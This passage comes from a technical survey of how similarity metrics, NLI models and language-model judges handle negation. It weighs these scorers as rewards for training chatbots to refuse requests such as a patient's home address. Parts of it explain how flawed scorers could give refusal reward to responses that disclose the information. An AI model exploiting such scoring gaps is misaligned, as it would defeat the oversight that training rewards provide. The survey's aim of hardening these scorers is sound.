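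On two sets of instructions, the product's encoder did slightly worse than guessing at detecting negations, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.44. It did even worse on instructions that weakened "must" to "should" (0 and 0.125) and on those that changed quantities or units (0.16 and 0.07). A reward that compares responses with "I must not share the address" might therefore also overlook a weakened version such as "I should not share the address, but here it is".

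A language model generated Frias's texts, mostly short instructions about software and clinical work, and one person labelled them. Frias ran every encoder locally, so the results don't cover commercial embedding models available only as online services.

### Early tests of BERTScore

The first tests of BERTScore on reversed meanings came from machine translation. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (Saadany and Orăsan, 2021) examines translations that reverse the writer's sentiment. In one example, Twitter's translation tool dropped the "not" from a social media post that asked God not to forgive someone.

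In one test, researchers altered 100 restaurant reviews by hand and scored each altered version against the original. For "But the staff was so horrible to us", the harmless change replaced "us" with "him" and the critical one replaced "horrible" with "nice". After one critical change, the average BERTScore was still 0.85. The averages for critical and harmless changes differed by at most 0.03 for BERTScore and for the older metrics BLEU and METEOR.

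In a sentence that called a restaurant's pizza "the best", changing "best" to "worst" gave a BERTScore of 0.86. Replacing "crusted" with "layer", which left the praise intact, gave 0.90. The edit that kept the praise correctly scored higher, but a margin of 0.04 can easily disappear when such an edit changes more than one word.

This happens in real translations of tweets. One translation replaced "happiness" with "anger", kept most of the other words, and scored 0.89. A translation of a different tweet preserved the sentiment but opened with "My love is like clouds" where the reference had "Sweetie like clouds", and it scored only 0.52. The scores are not directly comparable because the references differ, but they show that rewording can lower a score far more than reversing the sentiment.

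On average, BERTScore did respond to sentiment errors in the tweets. For 1,400 English tweets compared with their back-translations, it fell steadily as the number of errors rose. For 300 tweets translated from Arabic and Spanish, it averaged 0.08 lower when the sentiment was wrong. Many of these errors involved a mistranslated idiom, hashtag or ambiguous word, and the changes to the reviews included opposites such as "nice" for "horrible". The 0.85 is therefore better evidence about reversed sentiment in general than about the word "not".

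*Semantic Similarity as a Window into Vector- and Graph-Based Metrics* (Leung, Wein and Schneider, 2022) tested BERTScore and Sentence-BERT, an early sentence encoder. According to Anschütz and colleagues, the test covered 20 sentence pairs, and both scorers gave high similarities to negated sentences. Twenty pairs can show that the problem exists but not how often it occurs. Anschütz and colleagues also describe a 2022 comparison in which Koch and colleagues damaged sentences in several ways. Scores fell for most kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negations.

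These studies are now mainly of historical interest. BERTScore's results can change with the language model the user chooses to supply its embeddings. Still, the studies' conclusion has become common knowledge. *Examining the Metrics for Document-Level Claim Extraction in Czech and Slovak* (2025) lists negation as the most prominent weakness of embedding-based metrics and adds a language-model judge partly for that reason.

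### DEMETR's measure of sensitivity

The largest of these BERTScore tests uses DEMETR, a collection of about 31,000 deliberately damaged translations. Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) machine-translated 100 sentences from each of ten languages into English and corrected the results where necessary. They then introduced one error at a time, of 35 kinds, from a missing full stop to a reversed meaning. They wrote the negations by hand, for example changing "recommended the resignation" to "didn't recommend the resignation".

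Different metrics use different scales, so a drop of 0.05 can be large for one metric and small for another. Karpinska and colleagues therefore divide each drop by the drop for an empty translation. If r is the reference, t the good translation, t′ the damaged one and S the metric, the sensitivity for one example is

z = (S(r, t) − S(r, t′)) / (S(r, t) − S(r, empty))

They then average z over all the examples of an error. Suppose a good translation scores 0.80 and an empty one 0.20. A sensitivity of 0.15 means the error lowers the score by 15% of the 0.60 gap between them, or 0.09, to 0.71. Values can exceed 1 because some damaged translations score below an empty one.

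Anschütz and colleagues give the figures for two scorers before any retraining. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the score is the cosine between the two embeddings.

| Change to the translation | BLEURT-20 | all-mpnet-base-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by an unrelated sentence | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| All words shuffled | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| One name replaced by another | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Last word repeated four times | 0.17 | 0.02 |
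| Negated | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| One number replaced by another | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Negating a translation lowers its score less than a fifth as much as making it completely unrelated to the reference. BLEURT-20 penalizes repeating the last word slightly more than reversing the meaning. Still, neither scorer ignores negation. For all-mpnet-base-v2, negating the sentence lowered the cosine similarity more than any other single error did, and far more than a wrong number. A refusal reward based on this encoder would detect the "not", but the penalty might be too small to outweigh differences in wording.

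BERTScore had a sensitivity of 0.21 to negation and 0.15 to opposites, the highest of the metrics in the original study. It was more sensitive to the trivial change of writing the whole sentence in lower case (0.33), and much less sensitive to a wrong number (0.044).

One DEMETR result seems to contradict negation blindness. Karpinska and colleagues counted how often each metric scored the good translation above the damaged one. For critical errors, a group that includes negations, BERTScore did so 98.11% of the time, BLEURT-20 98.78%, and BLEU 80.29%.

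The high percentages are compatible with the low sensitivities because the two translations differ only in the error, so even a tiny penalty for it ranks them correctly. In refusal training, BERTScore would probably also rank "I cannot share the address" above "I can share the address" when the reference is a refusal with similar wording. It is harder to rank a refusal in different words above "I can share the address", because the penalty for reversing the meaning then has to exceed the penalty for rewording. DEMETR can't show whether it does because, apart from the human references, it contains no faithful rewrites to compare with the negations.

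### When a high score is correct

One could object that a sentence and its negation should get a high similarity score, since they share a topic and often belong in the same search results. The mistake would then be using the score to judge whether two texts agree.

Human ratings partly support the objection, because people disagree about how similar a sentence is to its negation. *A Dynamic, Interpreted CheckList for Meaning-oriented NLG Metric Evaluation* (2022) points out that judgements of negations and opposites differ between SICK and another collection of rated sentence pairs. A scorer that matches one set of ratings may therefore look wrong on the other.

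In search, a high score causes little trouble when the query is a plain topic, but it can be wrong when the query itself contains a negation. Kuan and Lee tested models that search sound recordings and found that, given a query such as "no cat meowing sound", they still tended to favour recordings with the unwanted sound. The models' preferences with negated and ordinary queries had a correlation of 0.76 for CLAP, a widely used model of this kind, and 0.94 for the newer WAVE-7B, so the "no" made even less difference to WAVE-7B.

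Removing duplicates also requires more than topic similarity. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, includes a filter that treats two documents as redundant if their cosine exceeds 0.95. In 20–90% of Frias's test cases, depending on the encoder, the filter discarded a document that conflicted with the one it kept. Someone searching the remaining documents might never learn that the sources conflicted.

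The objection fails for judging answers, where the goal is to check whether a response agrees with a reference. LlamaIndex, a similar toolkit, has an evaluator that accepts an answer if its cosine similarity with the reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's texts, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of wrong answers. A different threshold could change those percentages, so the difference between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers is more informative. That difference was only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points across nine encoder configurations.

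A reward for refusals has the same purpose as such an evaluator. If a user asks for Anna Weber's address, a refusal and a disclosure are both on topic, so topic similarity can't distinguish them. It can only penalize responses that change the subject. Developers therefore need a scorer that gives more weight to negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes one attempt to train encoders that do this and reports large gains on negation benchmarks.

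### From test sentences to whole responses

Nearly all of these tests use single sentences. Karpinska and colleagues limited DEMETR to sentences of 15 to 25 words, mostly from news and informational writing. Frias used short instructions, and almost all the Dutch job skills in Keuren and colleagues' study have fewer than ten tokens. A chatbot's answer to a harmful request can be hundreds of words long, so a minimal pair represents a short compliant answer better than a long one.

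The negations are also simpler than those in real refusals. The program Cao used works only on verbs, and Anschütz and colleagues acknowledge that it mishandles sentences such as "I have not yet been there", where removing the "not" also requires changing "yet". It cannot turn "I can give you the address" into "Sorry, but medical records are confidential", which withholds the address without negating anything. The tests show how scorers handle an added or removed "not", but indirect refusals need separate tests.

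The tests also usually negate the text being scored, whereas in refusal training the "cannot" is in the reference. Swapping the two texts doesn't change cosine similarity or BERTScore's F1, but it may change BLEURT-20's score, because that model takes the reference and the response as distinct inputs.

Adding "not" to a sentence also provides little evidence about how scores treat responses that withhold some things and provide others. "I can give you the phone number but not the address" and "I can give you the address but not the phone number" contain the same words, so their cosine in the toy model is exactly 1. Kuan and Lee tested the same kind of swap by exchanging the present and absent sounds in descriptions of audio. In CLAP, the swapped descriptions had a similarity of 0.70, higher than the 0.58 for descriptions that named different sounds. In WAVE-7B, the swapped descriptions had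 a similarity of 0.90. If text encoders behave similarly, a similarity reward could give a nearly full score to a response that withheld the phone number and disclosed the address when it should have done the opposite.

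## Negation tests of inference models and language-model judges

A sentence encoder embeds each text separately, so the weight it gives "cannot" in the clinic's stored refusal doesn't depend on the response. A model that reads the two texts together can give "cannot" more weight when the other text contains "can". NLI models usually read texts together, and so do language-model judges, which are prompted to grade a response against written criteria. NLI models beat BERTScore at spotting negated sentences, but they have also learned shortcuts that could cause errors on refusals.

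### How an NLI model reads two texts

In NLI, the premise is the text taken as given, and the hypothesis is the text checked against it. Current NLI models usually join the two into one input, and each layer updates every token's embedding using the other tokens, including those in the other text. The word "can" in a response may therefore get a different embedding when the reference says "cannot" than when it says "can".

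The last layer produces three numbers, one each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to 1:

pⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ)

If the three numbers are 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

The training labels also help, because NLI examples have a label for contradiction, which the similarity benchmark's rating scale lacks. Reading both texts makes it possible for a model to compare them properly, but what it learns to do depends on its training examples.

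### From three probabilities to a score

Chen and Eger (2022), in *MENLI*, used existing NLI models to score translations and summaries. Writing e, n and c for the probabilities of entailment, neutral and contradiction, they tried five formulas:

e, −c, e − n, e − c, and e − n − 2c

They also tried three directions: the reference as premise, the scored text as premise, and the average of both. The direction matters because one text can entail another without the reverse being true. "I cannot share any patient's details" entails "I cannot share Anna Weber's address", but the second doesn't entail the first. Two texts that entail each other mean the same thing. For translations, the plain probability e, averaged over both directions, worked well.

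Each of their tests had a reference, a paraphrase of it, and a copy of it with an error. For the reference "Emerging economies will remain weak", the paraphrase was "Emerging markets will remain weak" and the copy was "Emerging economies won't remain weak". A good metric should score the paraphrase higher than the copy. This comparison was not possible with DEMETR.

| Metric | Right choice, all errors | Right choice, errors of meaning | Correlation with human ratings of translations |
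|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 65.3% | 60.9% | 0.620 |
| BLEURT | 74.8% | 79.8% | 0.708 |
| NLI model built on RoBERTa | 85.0% | 92.1% | 0.451 |
| NLI model built on DeBERTa | 86.6% | 92.3% | 0.439 |

Two natural language inference (NLI) metrics, based on the BERT successors RoBERTa and DeBERTa, chose correctly between a paraphrase and a negated copy more than 90% of the time. In one example, the reference called the choice of US president "critically important for Mexicans". COMET, a metric trained on human ratings, gave the paraphrase 1.067 and the negated copy a higher score of 1.086. The RoBERTa-based NLI metric gave them 0.974 and 0.044.

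Chen and Eger also compared light paraphrases with heavier ones. The heavier rewording lowered the accuracy of the NLI metrics by about 2 percentage points, and that of other metrics by as much as 15. This may be the most encouraging result for refusals, since similarity rewards are weakest at handling rewording.

The last column of the table shows the cost. NLI metrics agreed less well than BERTScore with people's ratings of ordinary translations, and they were mostly no better than chance at noticing typos and scrambled word order. A reward based on an NLI score alone might therefore accept garbled refusals. A weighted average can reduce both problems:

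C = w × N + (1 − w) × M

Here N is the NLI score and M is the other metric, both rescaled from 0 to 1. With w = 0.2, BERTScore's accuracy on the altered sentences improved by about 24%, which would take it from 65% to about 81%. Its correlation with human ratings also rose slightly.

The negation result has a weakness, because the text whose polarity differs from the reference is always the wrong choice in these tests. A model could pass by labelling every mismatch in negation words as a contradiction, without working out what either sentence means. This shortcut can't fully explain the result, since the NLI metrics did about as well on wrong names, numbers and pronouns. But it would do harm in refusal training, where it would treat "Sorry, but medical records are confidential", which has no negation word, as contradicting a stored refusal that contains "cannot".

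### What NLI training data teach about "not"

Earlier research gives good reason to suspect this shortcut, and much of it concerns SNLI and MultiNLI, two large NLI datasets from the 2010s. Crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses for it: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. Adding a negation is an easy way to write a false sentence. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

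Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier to guess the label from the hypothesis alone. It was right 67% of the time on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, while always guessing the most common label would score about 35%. "Nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were strong signs of contradiction. Full NLI models seemed to use such clues too. The best of three scored 93.4% on the SNLI examples that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) found that models which saw only the hypothesis did clearly better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten NLI datasets.

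Negation accounts for only a small part of this. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI pairs with a negation were contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance, but that only 3.3% of contradictions had a negation. InferSent, a sentence encoder trained on NLI data, still learned to treat a negation in just one of the two sentences as a sign of contradiction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) studies the broader problem by training a newer language model on hypotheses alone to measure how much they reveal about the labels.

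Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) also found, in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, that negations were rare in NLI benchmarks and that a model could often ignore them and still choose the right label. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (2022) extended the finding to other language tasks. A model can therefore do well on these datasets without working out what a "not" applies to, either by treating it as a sign of contradiction or by skipping it.

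Hossain and colleagues built a benchmark in which negation matters. According to *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025), they drew 500 pairs from each of three datasets (SNLI, MultiNLI and the older RTE) and made three new versions of each pair by negating the main verbs. People then labelled the resulting 4,500 pairs. The leading NLI models of 2020 performed poorly on them.

More training on negation helps with the patterns it covers. "She owns a dog" entails "She owns an animal", but negation reverses the direction, so "She does not own an animal" entails "She does not own a dog". *ScoNe* (2023) notes that BERT failed on such reversals after training on SNLI and MultiNLI, and succeeded after further training on similar examples. But *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) tested a RoBERTa model that had already trained on negated pairs, and it still had trouble when a negation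 was part of another word, as in "nobody", or applied to a quantity, as in "not all". A partial refusal such as "I can share some of the record, but not all of it" depends on a negated quantity.

### Stress tests with irrelevant negations

A second line of research added negations that should make no difference. Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in a MultiNLI test set. The phrase is always true, so the correct labels stay the same. In a separate test they appended "and true is true", which has no negation. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, repeated both tests on BERT and two of its successors.

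| Model | Original accuracy | With "and true is true" | With "and false is not true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six models from 2018 | 70.5% | 53.3% | 47.2% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% |

Most of the drop in the last column also appears in the column beside it, where the added phrase contains no negation, although people often cite the last column as evidence that "not" misleads NLI models. RoBERTa loses 26 percentage points when "and true is true" is added, and only 5 more with the negated phrase. XLNet is the clearest exception, losing a further 11 points with the negated phrase.

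The types of error also don't suggest that the models treat "not" as a sign of contradiction. Naik and colleagues looked for an increase in false contradictions and found none. Their models wrongly chose "neutral" more often, probably because the extra words made the two sentences less alike. BERT and XLNet also mostly mistook entailment for neutral, while RoBERTa mostly mistook neutral for entailment. So the stress tests are good evidence that odd additions confuse these models, but weaker evidence of a problem with negation in particular.

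Training on the added phrase didn't solve the problem in general. After one of the 2018 models was trained on examples with "and false is not true", its accuracy on that test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, but it scored only 49.0% when the test used "green is not red" instead.

Shared wording can cause errors in NLI models, as it does in similarity scorers. Naik and colleagues also replaced single words with their opposites, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The best of the 2018 models recognized 36.4% of these contradictions, and about 86% of all the errors were false entailments between sentences that shared nearly all their words. Those models encoded each sentence separately, while the models that Aspillaga and colleagues tested encoded both together and scored between 64% and 75%. These models were also trained on far more text, so joint encoding may explain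 only part of the improvement.

Adding text to the premise did little harm. Appending five copies of "and true is true" to each premise lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 90.0% to 87.5%. If this holds more widely, a wordy chatbot response should be the premise, and the statement checked against it should be short.

### Why contradiction is the wrong test for a refusal

Even an NLI model without any of these faults would be a poor judge of refusals if it compared each response with a stored refusal. The table below assumes a model that always gives the correct label. In the middle column, the premise is the response and the hypothesis is the stored refusal, "I cannot give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber". In the last column, the premise states what the user asked and quotes the whole response, and the hypothesis is "The response declines the request."

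| Response | Label for the stored refusal | Label for "The response declines the request" |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm not able to give you Anna Weber's home address." | Entailment | Entailment |
| "Sorry, but medical records are confidential." | Neutral | Entailment |
| "I can give you the home address of the patient Anna Weber: 14 Mill Lane." | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| "The address is 14 Mill Lane." | Neutral | Contradiction |

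In the middle column, the confidentiality notice and the bare address are both neutral. All five of Chen and Eger's formulas use only the three probabilities, so each gives the refusal and the disclosure the same score.

Adding a similarity score could make this worse, because that score would then break the tie. In the toy model, "The address is 14 Mill Lane" has a cosine of 0.25 with the stored refusal, since both contain "the" and "address", while the confidentiality notice has a cosine of 0.

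The hypothesis in the last column separates the two refusals from the two disclosures because it describes what the response does. It also needs no stored refusal, so a refusal can use any wording. The same hypothesis detects over-refusal when the request is benign, such as one for the clinic's opening hours.

The older research can help developers word the hypothesis. "The response does not give the address" would be a risky choice, because negation in the hypothesis is associated with the contradiction label in SNLI and MultiNLI. Affirmative wording has a smaller bias toward entailment, which the models in *Not another Negation Benchmark* predicted more often when the hypothesis had no negation. A developer could therefore check two affirmative statements, "The response declines the request" and "The response gives Anna Weber's address", and count a refusal only if the model accepts the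 first and rejects the second. This would also help with responses that apologize but still disclose the address.

These arguments concern the correct labels, which real NLI models might not predict. SNLI's premises are descriptions of personal photos, which have little in common with a chatbot conversation. Long inputs are another difficulty, since most NLI models were trained on single sentences. One method avoids them by splitting a document into sentences, scoring each one and combining the results. When Chen and Eger tried it on altered summaries, it was right 53% of the time, compared with 72% for the same NLI model applied to the whole text. Language models handle long texts and written instructions much better, so they are the more natural choice for this kind of check.

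### How language models answer negated questions

Language models also have trouble with negation. *Language models are not naysayers* (2023) tested the models of its time on several NLI benchmarks, including the 4,500 pairs from Hossain and colleagues. Scores were mostly low. Larger models did hardly any better and sometimes worse, even when the prompt said the task required reasoning about negation.

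A wrong answer to a negated question might only show that the model doesn't know the subject. Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, therefore focused on cases where a model understands the original question but misses the change when a negation reverses it. They also call this "negation blindness", but they mean a fault in how a model answers, not in how a scorer compares two texts.

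In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea on a large scale. They added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six benchmarks, which gave 105,048 pairs of ordinary and negated questions. They counted how often a model that had answered the ordinary question correctly gave the same answer to the negated one, such as "Madrid" for "What is not the capital of Spain?"

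| Model | Same answer repeated |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.1% |

The other three models fell within this range. When the models did change their answer, the new answer was usually of the right type, such as another city. Models repeated their original answer more often when they were more confident of it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if they used that answer to decide what to exclude.

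The cause resembles the problem with embeddings, where negation is present but has too little weight. Yoon and colleagues found a component in Gemma 3-12B that normally attends to words such as "Spain" to retrieve the answer. When the model handled the negation correctly, the component's attention to those words fell from 36% to 9%. When the model repeated its answer, the attention fell only from 38% to 17%, so the "not" had an effect but was too weak to change the answer. Training that required a stronger correction for more confident answers raised the rate of changed answers from 47% to 85% on benchmarks outside the training set.

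"What is not the capital of Spain?" is an odd question, and a model may repeat "Madrid" because it treats the "not" as a mistake. The result still matters for prompts that rely on a single "not", but it doesn't measure how often models misunderstand negation in ordinary text.

### An audit of "should" and "should not"

In *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford his daughter's surgery and considers robbing a store. The models had to agree or disagree with statements such as "They should rob the store" and "They should not rob the store". Agreeing with "should" endorses the robbery, and so does disagreeing with "should not". A consistent model therefore endorses the action equally often with either wording.

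In the best-known result, four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the wording was "should" and 77% when it was "should not". Elkins and Chun conclude that many models read a prohibition as permission. Converting the endorsement rates back to agreement rates suggests a different explanation.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | A consistent model's agreement with "should not" |
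|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 76% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 75% |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 37% | 79% | 63% |

The small models agreed with the two statements about equally often, and rejected each about three times in four. They may have ignored the "not", or they may tend to disagree with any statement. Neither explanation means that they read "should not" as "should" and then recommended the robbery. The commercial models came much closer to consistency.

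The audit also used longer statements, such as the claim that the repairman should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. Endorsement rose to 57% for the US models and 100% for the small open ones with these statements. But few people would phrase a prohibition that way, and the study has no human answers for comparison.

To compare models, Elkins and Chun subtract each model's lowest endorsement rate across the four wordings from its highest. The difference ranged from 0.00 for Gemini-3-Flash to 0.89 for LLaMA-3.2-1B, a model far smaller than any commercial one. A version of Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.23, against 0.48 for the version that doesn't. This is only one pair of models, but it suggests that a judge may handle negation better if it reasons before grading.

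### From answering questions to grading responses

A model that often fails at answering negated questions can still judge accurately whether an answer was repeated. Yoon and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to make this judgment, and it matched the majority of three human annotators in 100 of 102 decisions. When the same model answered the questions itself, it repeated its answer in 52% of cases. Grading was easier because the model was given both answers. But recognizing that "Madrid" and "Madrid" are the same doesn't require understanding the "not" in the question, so this result shows little about how well the model grades negated text.

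Another of Luna's tasks, which did depend on negation, was to check whether each negated question reversed the whole original question or only part of it. Luna agreed with the human majority in 85% of 240 cases. The annotators were unanimous in only 77%, and disagreed mostly about "never", which can mean "at no time" as well as "not". Luna applied the criterion strictly to that extra meaning, and questions with "never" made up 84% of those it rejected. Its disagreements with people therefore seem to come more from differences over meaning than from blindness to negation.

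Grading a refusal is probably closer to the easier task. To decide whether a response discloses Anna Weber's address, a judge mainly has to look for an address, and the word "cannot" matters less. The greater risk is negation in the judge's instructions. With "The response must not reveal the address", the grade depends on the judge interpreting a single "not" correctly, whereas asking "Does the response reveal the address?" avoids the negation.

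An affirmative question doesn't protect against a judge that tends to answer no. Such a judge would answer no to "Does the response reveal the address?" even when the response reveals it, and the model in training would earn the reward meant for a refusal. For models that handle negation unreliably, Elkins and Chun recommend asking in both forms and flagging answers that conflict. A developer could also ask "Does the response withhold the address?" and, if the judge answers no to both questions, discard its grade before it becomes a reward.

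## Experiments that make scorers sensitive to negation

A developer can try to repair a similarity scorer instead of replacing it with an NLI model or a judge. Two well-documented repairs retrain an encoder on negated sentences. A third changes only how much each dimension of an embedding counts in the cosine. These repairs also test what causes negation blindness. If a scorer improves while its encoder stays the same, the embeddings must already have contained information about negation. Retraining gives weaker evidence of this because it can add information that the encoder lacked, though a repair that needs little data suggests that the encoder already had most of what it needed.

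### CANNOT, NegMPNet and NegBLEURT

Anschütz and colleagues wanted scorers to give low scores to negations and high scores to paraphrases, so they needed examples of both. They started with about 17,000 pairs of sentences with opposite meanings. Most came from a collection of Wikipedia claims paired with false versions, which often differ only by a "not" or an antonym. They discarded pairs with a word overlap below 0.55 or a length difference of four words or more, since many of those differed in other ways too. Another 271 pairs came from two NLI test sets. They made the last 2,110 by negating sentences from online reviews with the program that Cao later reused.

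Next, they had a language model paraphrase each original sentence and added a copy of every pair in reverse order. The resulting dataset, CANNOT, has 68,780 pairs, half of them negations with a target score of 0 and half paraphrases with a target score of 1. To keep the scorers sensitive to other errors, they mixed in 9,264 machine translations with human quality ratings.

They trained two scorers on about 62,000 of these examples. They made NegMPNet by training all-mpnet-base-v2 for one pass through the data, with a loss that moves paraphrases closer together than negated pairs. They made NegBLEURT by training a very small version of BLEURT, with embeddings of 128 numbers instead of the usual 768, for 500 steps to predict the target scores.

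The table gives sensitivities on DEMETR, where 1 means that an error lowers the score as much as deleting the whole translation would.

| Change to the translation | all-mpnet-base-v2 | NegMPNet | BLEURT-20 | NegBLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| One word replaced by its opposite | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| One name replaced by another | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
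| All words shuffled | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Replaced by an unrelated sentence | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.64 |

A negation now lowers NegMPNet's score 63% as much as an unrelated sentence does, up from 14% before training. For NegBLEURT the equivalent figure is 57%. Its score drops more than NegMPNet's for a negation (0.93 against 0.65), but it also drops far more for an unrelated sentence. The last two columns are not a before-and-after comparison, because BLEURT-20 is a different and much larger model than the one NegBLEURT started from.

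Both scorers have other weaknesses after training. Shuffling the words in a text barely changes NegBLEURT's score. A wrong name lowers NegMPNet's score less than it did before training, so NegMPNet might give nearly full credit to a refusal that names the wrong patient.

Training also made NegMPNet worse at search. Its average score on 20 search datasets fell from 43.10 to 36.12. Two of the largest losses were on ArguAna, where the task is to find a counterargument (46.52 to 19.51), and SciFact, where evidence against a claim counts as a good result (65.57 to 30.83). Separating opposed texts should lower scores on such tasks, but it can't be the whole explanation, because NegMPNet's score for financial questions fell almost as steeply, from 49.96 to 26.89. NegMPNet did become much better at sorting Amazon reviews into positive and negative, improving from 67.13 to 86.10.

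### HedgeTriple and NevIR

*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* introduces HedgeTriple, a dataset of sentence triples. Each triple has an anchor, such as "I will go to school", a hedged version, "I will probably go to school", and a negated version, "I will not go to school". Training pulls the hedged version towards the anchor and pushes the negated version away from it.

GPT-3.5 wrote the hedged and negated versions. It was prompted for four negations of each anchor: one of the verb, one with a word such as "no" or "never", one with a prefix or suffix such as "un-" or "-less", and one with an opposite. For a caption about a plane flying in a blue sky, the version with an opposite was "The yellow plane is grounded." GPT-3.5 was also prompted for two hedges and given random cues for them, because it otherwise kept using the same few. Some cues contain a negation, such as "not entirely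 clear", so an encoder can't do well just by moving every sentence with a "not" away from the anchor.

After a filter removed versions that strayed too far from their anchors, about 31,000 anchors remained. Combining each anchor's four negations with its two hedges gives eight triples, or 248,000 in total. The loss for training on them is

L = −Σ log( exp(cos(q, p)) / (exp(cos(q, p)) + Σₙ exp(cos(q, n))) )

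q is the anchor, p is its hedged version and n runs over the negated sentences. Suppose there is one negated sentence, and both it and the hedge have a cosine of 0.8 with the anchor. The fraction is then 1/2 and the loss is 0.69. If training lowers the negation's cosine to 0.4, the loss falls to 0.51. With one negated sentence, the loss depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so it rewards scoring the hedge above the negation but doesn't require any particular score.

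The trained encoder, HedgeMPNet, also starts from all-mpnet-base-v2. The paper illustrates the effect with sentences compared with "Global warming is real."

| Sentence | Cosine before training | Cosine after training |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no doubt that global warming is real." | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| A statement that the evidence is too weak to call it real | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| "Global warming is a hoax." | 0.81 | 0.39 |

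Before training, the flat denial scored highest. After training, it scored lowest, although it contains no negation word, and the sentence with "no doubt" scored highest. In this example, at least, the encoder responds to more than the presence of "no" or "not".

*NevIR* (2023) is a broader test, a search benchmark built from pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each pair comes with two queries, one for each document. A model gets credit only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that overlooks the negation tends to rank the same document first both times, so it can score far below 25%.

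Retraining raised the score of all-mpnet-base-v2 from 8.10% to 40.56%, producing HedgeMPNet. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports 39.0% for GritLM-7B, the best encoder it tested without extra negation training, which has about 60 times as many parameters as HedgeMPNet. Models that read the query and the documents together still scored well above HedgeMPNet, with 65.2% for a specialized ranking model and 77.3% for the language model o3-mini.

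HedgeMPNet's average search score fell to 35.75, slightly below NegMPNet's. Another version of the encoder trained on the same hedges but took its negated sentences from an older dataset, which mostly added "not" to the verb. This version scored 9.83% on NevIR, and its score on a smaller set of search tests stayed at about 48. With the four kinds of negation, the encoder's NevIR score rose to 40.56% and its score on those tests fell to 34.61. The varied negations seem to have caused both the gain on NevIR and the loss on search.

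### Cao's re-weighting of embedding positions

Cao left the encoder alone and changed only the cosine. The method needs examples that consist of a text T, a paraphrase P and a negation N. For each position k of the embedding, it calculates how much that position adds to the paraphrase's cosine and subtracts what it adds to the negation's:

vₖ = TₖPₖ / (‖T‖ × ‖P‖) − TₖNₖ / (‖T‖ × ‖N‖)

A positive value means that the position helps the paraphrase outscore the negation. Cao averages these values over all the examples and divides them by the largest average. If v̄ₖ is the result for position k, its weight is

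wₖ = exp(a × v̄ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(a × v̄ⱼ)

The number *a* sets the strength of the weighting. When *a* is 0, every position has the same weight and the score is the ordinary cosine. When *a* is 2, the most helpful position gets about 7.4 times the weight of one that makes no difference. The scorer multiplies both embeddings by these weights, position by position, and then takes the cosine.

An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. Let T be (4, 3, 1), its paraphrase P be (2, 4, 1) and its negation N be (4, 3, −1), so that T and N differ only in the third position. The ordinary cosine with T is 0.90 for the paraphrase and 0.92 for the negation. If the first two positions make no difference on average over the training examples and *a* is 1, the third position gets 2.72 times the weight of each of the others. The paraphrase then scores 0.92 and the negation 0.54.

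The gain in Cao's tests was smaller. Across eight recent encoders, the paraphrase outscored the negation in 81.93% of cases on average, up from 77.25%. The correlation between the cosines and human similarity ratings fell by about one percentage point. A developer can avoid that loss on other tasks by using the weights only when negation matters, since the encoder and its original embeddings haven't changed.

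These weights can't add information to an embedding, so the improvement confirms that ordinary cosine underused information the embeddings already contained. Each weight applies to a single position, so the method can't isolate a pattern spread across many positions. The remaining errors therefore don't prove that the negation is missing from the embeddings.

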